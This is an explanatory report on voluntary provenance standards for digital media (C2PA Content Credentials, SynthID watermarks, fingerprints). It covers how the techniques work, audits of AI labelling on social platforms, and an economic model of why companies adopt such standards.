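# Voluntary Provenance Standards for Digital Media: When They Work, When They Stall, and What They Imply for Frontier AI Safety Commitments

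## What provenance standards are and who must act for them to work

A provenance standard is an agreed technical way to record where a digital image, video, sound recording or text came from and what happened to it afterwards, in a form that other people can check. The main industry standard is Content Credentials, which is signed data embedded in a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which six technology and media organisations founded in 2021, writes the specification for Content Credentials. Many companies also use watermarks, which are faint signals in the content itself that software can detect but people cannot. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, watermarks images, audio, video and text.

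For most of their short history, these measures were voluntary. Companies began promising them in 2019 because they were worried about deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people, made with AI), and the worry grew once anyone could make a convincing picture by typing a sentence. No company can keep such a promise alone, because a mark is of little use unless other firms preserve and display it. Developers of the most capable AI models have since made voluntary promises about much more severe risks. The history of provenance promises offers some evidence of how such voluntary promises fare, if the two cases are similar enough.

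A news photographer might photograph a flooded street with a Google Pixel 10, a phone whose camera digitally signs its photographs. Someone else might use ChatGPT to generate a picture of a flooded street, showing a flood that never happened.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information about a file that is stored in the file itself, such as the time a photograph was taken and the model of the camera. Anyone with the right software can change ordinary metadata, but Content Credentials make such changes detectable.

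When the photographer presses the shutter, the phone writes short statements, called assertions in C2PA, about the picture. For the ChatGPT picture, one assertion names an AI system as the source. Another holds a hash, a number that a public formula computes from the file's contents. SHA2-256, one of the formulas in use, always produces a 256-bit number, however large the picture. Changing a single pixel produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same one.

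Software then wraps the assertions into a single claim and signs it. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls the bundle of assertions, claim and signature a "manifest", though its everyday name is "a Content Credential". Signing uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, inside the phone or on OpenAI's servers, and anyone can use the public key to check whether the claim still matches its signature.

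A certificate shows whose key it is. A certificate authority, an organisation that vets applicants, issues it to vouch that the key belongs to a particular company or product. Anybody could set up as an authority, so C2PA keeps a trust list of those that checking software should accept. Under the rules in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* documentation, an approved product must sign with a certificate that traces back to an entry on the list. To check the flood photograph, a program recomputes the hash, tests the signature and follows the certificate back to the trust list.

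If all of that succeeds, the program has established that the information is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a known trust list. This is how C2PA describes the result in its own explainer. The US National Security Agency and three partner agencies similarly describe the metadata, in the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), as claims by somebody who verifiably signed them. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) goes too far when it credits the cryptography with assuring that the signed information is accurate. If the photographer pointed the Pixel at a good print of the ChatGPT picture, the phone could correctly sign that its camera had taken a photograph, even though there was no flood.

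The other limit is that the manifest can be removed. A screenshot of either picture is a new file without a manifest, and the signature cannot prevent this.

### Watermarks

A watermark is embedded in a picture's pixels, so it stays with the picture when it is shared. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) describes two neural networks that Google DeepMind trained together. One makes changes too slight for people to notice, and the other detects them, even after someone has applied a filter, shifted the colours or compressed the file. OpenAI now adds both SynthID and signed metadata to its images, including those made with ChatGPT.

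Susser and colleagues point out that a signature should break when somebody alters the file, whereas an AI watermark should survive the alteration. Their description of AI watermarks as added during generation fits some methods, but SynthID adds its image watermark afterwards, as a separate step. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, chose this design so that the watermark would work with any image generator, which also made the system easy to lend to other companies. Because the step is separate, a person who runs an image model on their own computer can leave it out.

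Watermark detection is statistical, so the detector gives a score and its operator decides how high the score must be to count as a detection. Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks at a setting where the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures. At that setting, a platform that scanned a million unmarked photographs would raise about 1,000 false alarms. SynthID's first public version therefore included "possibly detected" as an answer between yes and no.

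Detecting the watermark means that at least part of the image very probably came from a generator that uses it. The hidden signal can also carry a few bits of further information, such as which model made the image. It doesn't record the image's editing history or show whether the image is misleading. It also isn't secure against a determined attacker, who may try to remove it from a fake or forge it onto a genuine photograph to discredit the photograph. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult.

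Watermark detectors look for a signal that somebody added on purpose, unlike "AI detectors" that guess from accidental flaws in a picture. Better generators leave fewer of those flaws. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, found that public debate often uses "watermarking" for signed metadata and visible notices as well, so a promise to "watermark" may mean any of the three.

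### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a compact description of the content that software computes and stores in a database, usually with a link to the manifest, without changing the picture itself. Unlike a hash, which changes completely when one pixel does, a robust fingerprint changes little when somebody resizes or compresses the picture, so software can still match a damaged copy. An early version came from Project Origin, a partnership of news organisations and Microsoft. As Microsoft (2021) described it, the publisher signs a video's fingerprint at publication and enters it in a ledger, where the viewer's browser or video player later looks it up.

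A match shows that the picture closely resembles a registered one. It cannot show that the registrant made the picture or was honest about it. A loose matching rule might also confuse pictures taken by two photographers standing side by side at the flood. A picture that nobody registered has no match.

C2PA combines the three techniques under the name "durable" Content Credentials. If a website strips the manifest from the flood photograph, a watermark or a fingerprint can lead a checking program to a stored copy of the manifest. The agencies behind the NSA's guidance recommend this combination over metadata alone.

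### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A picture with no provenance mark may be AI-generated or genuine. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance* guide, the company's tool may return "not detected" because someone stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark, or because the picture came from an older model or another company's model. Genuine photographs may also lack marks, since most cameras that people own predate the standard and photographers in dangerous places may have good reason to withhold details. The NSA and its partners therefore advise against treating unmarked media as less trustworthy, while C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust it is "Maybe".

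A missing mark is stronger evidence that a picture came from a camera when more AI-made pictures carry marks. In a feed of 1,000 pictures, for example, half might be AI-made, with one in ten of those still carrying a readable mark. The unmarked pictures would then be 450 from AI and 500 from cameras, so an unmarked picture would have a 47% chance of being AI-made, compared with 50% for any picture in the feed. If nine in ten AI pictures kept their marks, the chance would fall to 9%. Marking therefore becomes more valuable to each participant as others adopt it, which economists call a network benefit. Even at nine in ten, most of the AI pictures made to deceive would be among the unmarked ones.

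Susser and colleagues conclude that to deter people from stripping signed metadata, a platform would have to treat its absence as suspicious, which is fair only if authentic photographs carry metadata too. The agencies expect that once credentials are common, the public may on its own become suspicious of media that lack them.

### The chain of actors

Five things have to happen before someone scrolling through social media can learn where a flood photograph came from, and several companies control those steps.

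1. The camera marks the file. For the other picture, the image generator does.
2. Editing software preserves the mark and adds a record of its own changes.
3. The platform keeps the mark at upload, when it may compress and resize the picture.
4. The platform reads the mark and shows a label, meaning the notice a person sees, such as "AI-generated".
5. The viewer notices the label and understands it.

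The second link can fail without bad intent. If a newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, the hash no longer matches and the manifest can no longer be used to verify the picture. C2PA lets the editor partly repair this by opening the cropped version in a program that supports the standard and signing it again. The new signer then implicitly vouches for the crop, but the gap in the history remains, and a reader has to trust the newspaper instead of the camera.

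A platform can lose metadata during routine processing at upload, and Gowal and colleagues observe that stripping is often accidental. Platforms that keep the metadata also need to display it, because users learn nothing from a manifest that survives in a file but produces no label. OpenAI made the same point in 2026 when it wrote that labels help only where people encounter content.

The last link, how viewers interpret the label, is easy to forget because no company fully controls it. C2PA's explainer describes a badge indicating that a picture and its history are "authentic and intact". Viewers may well take this to mean that the picture is true, which the same explainer says a credential cannot establish. With an AI-made image, the risk is instead that a small icon will mean nothing to people who have never seen it explained.

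Each link depends on the one before it, so the losses multiply. If each of the five links worked for 80% of pictures, independently of the others, about 33% would reach a viewer who understood the label. If platforms kept the mark on only 5% of uploads and the other four links worked perfectly, the figure would be 5%, and better cameras could not raise it.

Durable credentials and watermarks reduce the number of parties who must act. A SynthID mark can survive a crop or an upload without the cooperation of the editing software or the platform. Someone must still run the detector, and Gowal and colleagues expect that checking most of what people share on the web will take far more computing than marking it. For now, much of the checking is left to viewers, and someone who has no doubts about the flood picture will not check it. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, explains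 that anyone can give a picture to Google's Gemini assistant and ask whether AI made it. In May 2026 Google also began to bring such checks to its search engine and its Chrome browser, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026).

### How the coalitions formed

Two groups began work on provenance separately in 2019. Adobe, The New York Times Company and Twitter announced the Content Authenticity Initiative on 4 November. *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (Adobe, 2019) describes its purpose as an industry standard for attribution that would let creators claim their work and audiences see who had altered it. Microsoft traces the other effort, Project Origin, to Davos in early 2019, where the director of a large news organisation watched several deepfakes of politicians and asked what could be done. Microsoft's researchers designed a system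 to follow a recording from the camera lens to the viewer's screen. By July 2020, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and The New York Times were leading the project together (EBU, 2020).

C2PA was formed on 22 February 2021 to merge the technical work of the two projects. C2PA (2021) lists six founders: Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that makes secure camera software. The founding announcement included the goal of giving platforms a way to "preserve and read" provenance data. But apart from Microsoft, which owned LinkedIn, none of the six ran a social network, so the coalition began with much more influence over how media is created than over how it is shared. Twitter had joined by the time the first specification came out in early 2022. By January 2025 C2PA had more than 200 members, and Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI sat on its steering committee.

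A single company, Google, developed the SynthID watermark. Google launched it on 29 August 2023, a month after leading AI developers had promised the White House that they would develop such marks, and at first offered it only to some cloud customers who used its Imagen image generator. Other firms adopted it later. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners.

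For more than three years after the first specification, C2PA had no formal programme to test whether products that claimed to support Content Credentials did so correctly and securely. It used an interim trust list to decide which signers its public checking website would accept. A conformance programme had a soft launch in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi certification. A company signs a legal agreement and submits evidence of how its product works and protects its keys. C2PA puts accepted products on a public list at one of two assurance levels, and the Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one. The programme also covers certificate authorities and software that reads credentials. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, and signers who relied on it will need new certificates when their old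 ones expire.

Being on the list shows buyers that a product can do the job, but it does not oblige platforms to preserve or display anything.

### Voluntary, mandatory and in between

A standard is voluntary when no law requires a company to follow it, even if everyone expects one. A legal mandate is a statutory duty backed by penalties. Companies have faced far more proposed mandates than enacted ones. Fábrega and colleagues collected 43 bills and laws on marking AI content, nearly all American, from 2022 to the start of 2025, and 36 were bills that failed.

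Several arrangements lie between the two. Companies may sign a code of practice to show how they meet a legal duty, which applies whether or not they sign. Google signed the European Union's code on AI-generated content on 24 July 2026, days before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to require machine-readable marks on such content. Governments can also require an agency to buy only cameras or software that support a standard, so a firm that declines to support it loses the sale but breaks no law. The NSA's guidance only urges defence contractors to adopt Content Credentials and does not make adoption a condition of their contracts.

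Actions taken in expectation of a law are the hardest to classify. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May 2026 that the company was combining SynthID and Content Credentials, less than three months before Article 50 was due to take effect. The step was voluntary by definition, but the date alone doesn't show whether OpenAI would have taken it without the law. The extension to text that October is easier to classify, because it covered only the EU and OpenAI gave compliance with the Act as the reason.

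### Four levels of uptake

Announcements of "adoption" can refer to very different things. Uptake, the extent to which a standard is in use, has four levels.

| Level | What the company has done | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | It has become a member of the coalition or signed the promise. | Any product that follows the standard |
| Shipped | At least one product can mark, preserve or read content as the standard asks. | Use, if people must find a setting and turn it on |
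| On by default | The product does so for ordinary users without any action on their part. | A label for the people who later see the content |
| Visible to the end user | People see a label where they come across the content. | Their understanding of it |

The levels apply to each role a company plays in the chain, so one company can be at different levels in different roles. Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and Gowal and colleagues report that all of its AI-generated imagery is marked with it, which places Google's generators at "on by default". The number of marked files does not measure how many people saw a label on one of them.

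## How to measure uptake: members, marked files and labels people see

Most published figures on provenance describe the first level of uptake, joining, because a coalition can count its members without testing anything. Finding out whether people see labels requires making AI pictures, posting them and checking what the platforms do with them, which a few journalists and researchers have done since 2025. Their results are far less encouraging than the membership figures and are easy to misread.

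### Members

The longest series of membership figures comes from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe leads. *Reaching Major Milestones with 1,000-Members, Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly* announced its 1,000th member just over three years after its launch in 2019. Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* put membership at more than 3,300 in September 2024. The Initiative welcomed its 4,000th member late that year and passed 5,000 eight months later, according to *5,000 members* (2025). By the end of 2025 it had more than 6,000, according to *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*.

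Those members include technology companies, camera makers, news publishers, individual creative professionals, researchers and charities, and each counts equally. A thousand photographers who join therefore raise the count a thousand times as much as one large platform does, even though the platform can change what hundreds of millions of people see if it starts to show labels. Viewers will see no labels on the photographers' work if the platforms they post on remove the metadata.

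Coalitions sometimes present membership as use. In February 2026 C2PA announced that more than 6,000 "members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials". The number matches the Initiative's membership a few weeks earlier, but the Initiative had not claimed that every member had a working product. It seems unlikely that all the researchers and charities among its members had one.

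Adobe similarly inferred too much from membership when it wrote in September 2024 that more than 90% of digital camera makers had committed to Content Credentials at the point of capture. Its evidence was that Canon, Fujifilm, Leica, Nikon and Sony had each joined the Initiative, C2PA or both. Adobe named only two cameras with the feature built in, both Leica models.

Even a seat on C2PA's steering committee, which brings influence over the standard, is not reliable evidence that a company marks its files. C2PA announced in September 2024 that Meta had joined the committee, but in March 2026 the online publication Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai generator.

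### Devices and marked files

The second level, shipped, counts products that can sign a file. Leica released the first camera with Content Credentials in 2023. In 2025 Samsung added them to its Galaxy S25 phones, Sony to a professional video camera and Google to the Pixel 10. These products don't all use the credentials in the same way. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes Samsung's feature as a way to show when somebody created or edited content with generative AI, which is narrower than signing every photograph.

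A company's reach can also make support look wider than it is. In February 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other companies, began to support Content Credentials. About 20% of the web uses its services, but Cloudflare preserves the credentials only if the site's owner or the content's creator turns that option on. The 20% is therefore an upper limit on the feature's coverage, and the number of sites that turned it on would be much more informative.

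Google's SynthID figures count marked files instead of products. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, Google had marked more than 10 billion items by May 2025 and more than 100 billion images and videos a year later. *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, an announcement by Richardson from between those dates, put the total at 20 billion. The watermark is on by default in Google's generators, so these counts reflect real use, unlike membership.

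These counts still lack a denominator. If people made ten times as many AI pictures that year, Google's total could have grown tenfold while the marked share of all AI pictures stayed the same. A running total also cannot fall, even if the marked share does.

People also check for the marks far less often than Google adds them. PPC Land reports that people had used the check in Google's Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026. This is about one check for every 2,000 marked images and videos, and some checks must have been on pictures SynthID never marked.

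Label counts measure uptake at the fourth level, where it is visible to the end user. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many AI videos on TikTok have no label.

### Testing the generators

To calculate a rate, a tester needs a defined set of products or pictures. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, examined 50 image generators, most of which they found through Google Search and Apple's App Store. Ten, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney, belonged to companies that ran their own models. Most of the other 40 were apps and websites that used somebody else's model, or demonstrations on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

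The researchers prompted each generator for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one an obvious deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. When a generator blocked the Trump prompt, they requested a picture of a flood in Maastricht instead. They searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and the two watermarks that had public detectors, and they read each company's documentation and any public code.

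Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) marked their output in a machine-readable way. Eight of the ten companies with their own models did so, compared with eleven of the other 40. The count is generous, since five of the nineteen marked only some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata, five of them following the C2PA standard, and eight used an invisible watermark, with Gemini using both.

Visible labels were much rarer. Nine of the 50 generators put one on the picture, but five of those let the user avoid it by changing a setting or paying for a subscription. The other four (8% of the 50) had a label that the user could not remove. A test with paid accounts would have found fewer than nine, because paying removed some of the labels.

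The 38% is a share of products, so ChatGPT counts the same as an obscure phone app. Because most of the large companies marked their output, the marked share of all AI pictures was probably well above 38%. For deliberate deception, the share of products may be the more useful measure, because someone who wants an unmarked picture needs only one generator that will provide it, and this test found 31.

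Marks also tended to be missing when one company used another company's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both offer watermarking with their image models, but the researchers could not detect the watermark in many of the apps that relied on those models. The researchers may have missed some marks, since a company could use an undisclosed watermark. A few sites also had no download button, and saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata.

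### Testing the platforms

In the simplest platform test, described in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight platforms removed the credentials, and only YouTube showed a disclosure. Viewers had to click to open the description that contained it, and its wording, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI.

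The reporters inspected the file before and after uploading it, so they could tell that OpenAI had marked the video and the platforms had removed the mark. But one clip is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and it may test a platform where it performs worst. Pinterest, for example, did not label this video, but it had only promised to label images.

Indicator published a larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks it put up 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

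Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. An outside tester cannot distinguish this from a platform never looking for the data. These audits therefore measure labels well but are a poor measure of whether platforms read marks.

For Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, one journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in October. Six months later, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested four platforms with ten generators in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They asked each generator for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, so they ended up with 17 files. They posted the files from an empty account on 21 September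 and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Share labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

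Besides their dates, the two columns differ because the September test used seven additional generators. It also took place seven weeks after Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began requiring generators to mark their output, so it no longer measures purely voluntary conduct. Instagram's rise still looks real, because it labelled all five September files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used.

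### Why the labels failed

LinkedIn and Pinterest both labelled 67% in March, but for different reasons. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, compared what the generators wrote into their files with what the platforms appeared to read. OpenAI, Google and Meta all used the same IPTC term for AI-generated content but did not put it in the same place.

| Generator | Where it recorded that AI made the content | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
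|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In a Content Credential | Labelled | Labelled | Apparently did not read it |
| Google | In a Content Credential, under another version of the specification | Labelled | Missed | Apparently did not read it |
| Meta | In an ordinary metadata field | Missed | Labelled | Labelled some |

So LinkedIn's 67% is a bad estimate of the chance that it would label a particular picture. The chance was close to 100% for a picture from Google or OpenAI and close to zero for one from Meta. If the journalist had left Meta out, LinkedIn would have had a perfect score with the same software. The choice of generators can affect an audit's headline figure as much as the platform's conduct does. This is a reason to ask for results by generator before comparing two audits.

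An easy fix, which the IPTC recommends, is for every generator to write the information in both the ordinary metadata field and Content Credentials, so that a platform needs to read only one of them. Pinterest would then probably have labelled Google's files too, because it read the metadata field but could not interpret Google's more complex version of Content Credentials.

The failures had changed by September, when 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal that Rijsbosch and colleagues could detect with free tools, but the platforms still failed to label many of them. TikTok says in its published policy that it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of OpenAI's two files, although both carried that metadata. YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI in March but did not label OpenAI's video in September. That is only one file, so it may be a fluke.

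Platforms labelled some files in which the researchers had found no hidden mark. The files from Luma, a video and image generator, had only a visible watermark, yet YouTube labelled the Luma video and Instagram labelled the Luma image. YouTube may have used its own detection system, which it introduced in May 2026. A rising label rate can therefore result from platforms getting better at detecting AI-generated media without hidden marks, as well as from wider use of provenance standards.

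Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, to see which signals had survived. Most of the metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools detect had survived, as one would expect of a watermark. TikTok consistently wrote a new mark into the files it had labelled, which another platform could in principle read.

### What people meet in their feeds

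Upload tests use files straight from the generator. Files in real posts have often been screenshotted or passed through an editing program, and some posters have removed the marks on purpose. To measure labelling in those conditions, a researcher has to collect strangers' posts and decide which are AI-generated. Software cannot yet identify them reliably. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen AI companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

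Rijsbosch and colleagues relied on human judgement to identify deepfakes. At the end of August 2026 they collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "war", "storm" and "politician", and five connected with AI. Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, with at least two of them judging each one. They used the EU's definition of a deepfake, which covers realistic fakes of places and events as well as people.

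The 400 posts from the risk-related searches included 43 deepfakes, and 14 of these (33%) carried a platform's AI label. Because there were so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 47%, even if the 43 were a random draw from all such deepfakes. The deepfakes in the sample with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

The gap between 61% in the upload test and 33% here probably reflects what happens to a file before anyone posts it. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers called a post AI-generated only when they saw clear signs and may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear carried a platform's AI label.

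The measured labelling rate also depends on how researchers find posts. The deepfakes found by searching for words such as "aigenerated" were labelled much more often, perhaps because creators who advertise their use of AI are also willing to tick the disclosure box. Audits that collect posts through AI hashtags therefore probably overstate labelling in general. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025) used such hashtags to gather more than 12,000 videos. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that 52% of those on YouTube and 38% of those on TikTok had labels, mostly added by the creators.

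The data may also include labels that few people see. Rijsbosch and colleagues count a notice in a post's description as a label, although a viewer must click once or twice to reach it. In their full collection, viewers could see 60% of AI labels on Instagram, 82% on YouTube and all of them on TikTok and X without clicking. Only labels visible without clicking belong at the fourth level of uptake.

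Advertising may be worse. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. The company's software flagged about one file in eleven as containing AI media, and two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed it. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, and its figure depends on its own detector. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of genuine files, for instance, roughly 700 of the 3,379 would be false alarms, but two disclosures among the remaining 2,700 would still be almost none.

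### Multiplying the links

Each audit measures one or two of the five links between the camera or generator and the viewer, so a reader may want to combine them. Suppose that each link holds 90% of the time and that the failures are independent. The share of pictures that reach a viewer with a label the viewer understands is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%.

Making one link perfect would only raise the share of pictures that get through to 66%. For that share to reach 90%, every link would have to work about 98% of the time.

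The links may not fail independently. In the IPTC's comparison, whether a platform could read a mark depended on which generator had written it. If each of the five links fails on 10% of pictures, the share that gets through the whole chain could be anywhere from 90%, if they all fail on the same pictures, to 50%, if each fails on different ones. To narrow that range, a tester has to follow the same pictures through the whole chain.

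The same caution applies to multiplying figures from separate studies. Instagram labelled 82% of the September uploads, and 60% of its labels in the August collection were visible without a click. If that 60% also applied to the uploads, about 49% of them would have shown a visible label. This is a reasonable rough estimate, but a tester could have recorded this share directly.

None of the upload tests covers editing software or how well viewers understand labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues review user studies of viewers' understanding, which had mixed results. Several found that labels help people recognise AI content. Others found that people were confused about what the labels mean, or that labelling some posts made people more inclined to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

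### Wrong labels and old results

The Washington Post's test, both of Indicator's tests and the September upload test used only AI-generated files, so they could measure missing labels but not false ones. A platform that put an AI label on every post would score 100% in all four. False labels do damage if they lead people to dismiss genuine news photographs as fakes. Adding ordinary camera photographs to the uploads would let testers count false labels too, with little extra work.

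Kuipers is a partial exception, having checked a sample of videos against each platform's own rules. TikTok missed many videos that its rules covered, while YouTube often labelled videos that its rules did not cover. Those extra labels may still be accurate, because a video can be AI-generated and fall outside a rule about realistic content. Comparing label rates alone would have hidden that the two platforms erred in opposite directions.

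User complaints might have been better evidence of false labels, but few platforms invite them. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, read the policies of 40 platforms and found that only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal when their own work was wrongly given an AI label. Nine platforms claimed to look for signals that generators embed in files. Five of the nine were the platforms Indicator audited, so a stated policy is also weak evidence of labelling.

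Small, one-off tests are another problem. One journalist posted the content for Indicator's second audit, and the September test used one new account on one day. Indicator also noticed that the device used for an upload could affect whether a label appeared, and a platform might treat established accounts differently from new ones. Repeating the test with several accounts and devices would show how much these differences matter.

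The results also go out of date quickly. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added no Content Credentials, but the Sora video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through OpenAI's developer site in September 2026 had them. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that by 11 November X was testing a new automatic system for labelling AI posts. Three weeks later, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labelling. The September figures for both platforms may no longer be accurate.

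## How to find the incentives behind adoption

Incompatible software explains only some of the missing labels in the audits. Companies also gain and lose different things when they adopt a provenance standard. A camera maker can charge photographers for a signature, but a social network that labels a popular video as AI-generated may lose some of the video's audience.

### A model of the decision

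A company has reason to adopt a standard when its gains exceed its losses:

b + n·s + pL > c + d(1 − s)

- b is the benefit the company would get even if nobody else adopted, such as sales of a new feature.
- n·s is the network benefit, where s is the share of rivals that have adopted and n is the value of having all of them do so.
- pL is the legal penalty the company expects to avoid: the probability p of a penalty multiplied by its size L.
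- c is the cost of building and running the system.
- d(1 − s) is the business the company loses to rivals that have not adopted. It shrinks as more of them do.

The idea of a network benefit goes back to work such as Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). The last term resembles a result in Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). When people must move to a new standard gradually, early adopters suffer disproportionately from incompatibility, which can lead to "excess inertia". Here the early companies lose business instead, but they have the same reason to wait.

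Setting the two sides equal and solving for s gives the tipping share, which is the share of rivals that must adopt before this company will:

s* = (c + d − b − pL) / (n + d)

Suppose b = 1, c = 2, d = 4 and n = 3, and no law is expected. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. A company that adopted alone would gain 1 and lose 6, so it would stay out. If all its rivals had adopted, it would gain 4 and lose 2, so it would join them. The tipping share is 5/7, or 71%. A legal threat worth 3, such as a 50% chance of a penalty of 6, would lower the tipping share to 2/7, or 29%.

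In an industry of ten such companies, each would wait for seven others to adopt if there were no threat, and for three if there were. Nobody would go first in either case, so adoption has to start with a company that has an unusually large benefit of its own or unusually little to lose. If the threat were worth more than 5, however, each company would adopt alone.

The model leaves out two things that matter for provenance. First, an image generator's marks become more useful mainly when platforms read them, and platforms are not the generator's rivals. Second, adoption involves more than one decision, and each level of uptake has its own drawbacks. Joining a coalition requires little and loses no audience, so even a small benefit justifies it, while showing a label to every viewer might hurt the business much more. One would therefore expect many members and few visible labels, which matches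 the membership figures and audits.

### Acting before a law

The term pL can affect a company's conduct before any law exists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models companies that cut pollution voluntarily to prevent stricter rules. The companies first choose how much to cut, and consumers then decide whether lobbying for a law is worth the cost of organising. If the companies have already cut enough, consumers don't lobby.

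To test this, the economists used American data on 17 toxic chemicals that no law restricted at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases, even after the economists allowed for the possibility that pollution leads people to join such groups. This supports the model, although conservationists are also customers and neighbours, so companies that worried only about their reputations might have behaved the same way.

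A company may adopt a standard to prevent a law or to prepare for one, and these are different motives. Maxwell and colleagues found that when consumers can organise very cheaply, companies may give up on preventing a law because they would have to make too large a voluntary cut in pollution. Once a law has passed, companies can only prepare for it or try to influence how officials apply it. Companies that marked media voluntarily in 2020 may have been trying to avoid regulation, but by 2026 it was too late to prevent the EU's marking duty.

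Companies that want to prevent a law also have a reason to recruit their competitors. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found that modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. A long membership list might therefore be politically useful even if many members don't mark any media. The experiments don't show that provenance coalitions recruited members for that purpose.

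An adoption date alone is rarely enough to identify a company's motive, because in the formula, raising either b or pL by three units lowers the tipping share by the same amount. Other details of the company's conduct can help separate the explanations.

| Motive | Conduct one would expect |
|---|---|
| Selling a product | The company charges for the feature or advertises it against competitors |
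| Reputation | It acts after public criticism and prefers steps that outsiders will notice |
| Elections | It acts shortly before a vote and does less afterwards |
| Expected law | Its action matches the law's date, territory and type of content |

### Adobe and the makers of cameras and phones

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, started early and had little to lose. Its customers pay for software, so Adobe does not lose viewers when a picture is labeled. With d = 0 and the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the tipping share falls from 71% to 33% without any legal threat. Many of Adobe's customers also want credit for their work. In October 2020, Adobe's *The Content Authenticity Initiative unveils content attribution tool within Photoshop and Behance* announced a preview of a feature that attached the creator's name, location and edit history to a picture.

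Reputation probably mattered too, because people can use Photoshop to make convincing fakes. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, warned that if manipulated images became common, people "will not believe the lies nor the truth" (Vanian, 2020, *How Adobe plans to fight the scourge of deepfakes*). The announcement came two weeks before a US presidential election, but Adobe offered the preview only to selected customers over the following weeks, so it could have done little to protect that vote. The election may explain some of the publicity, but it does little to explain why Adobe built the product.

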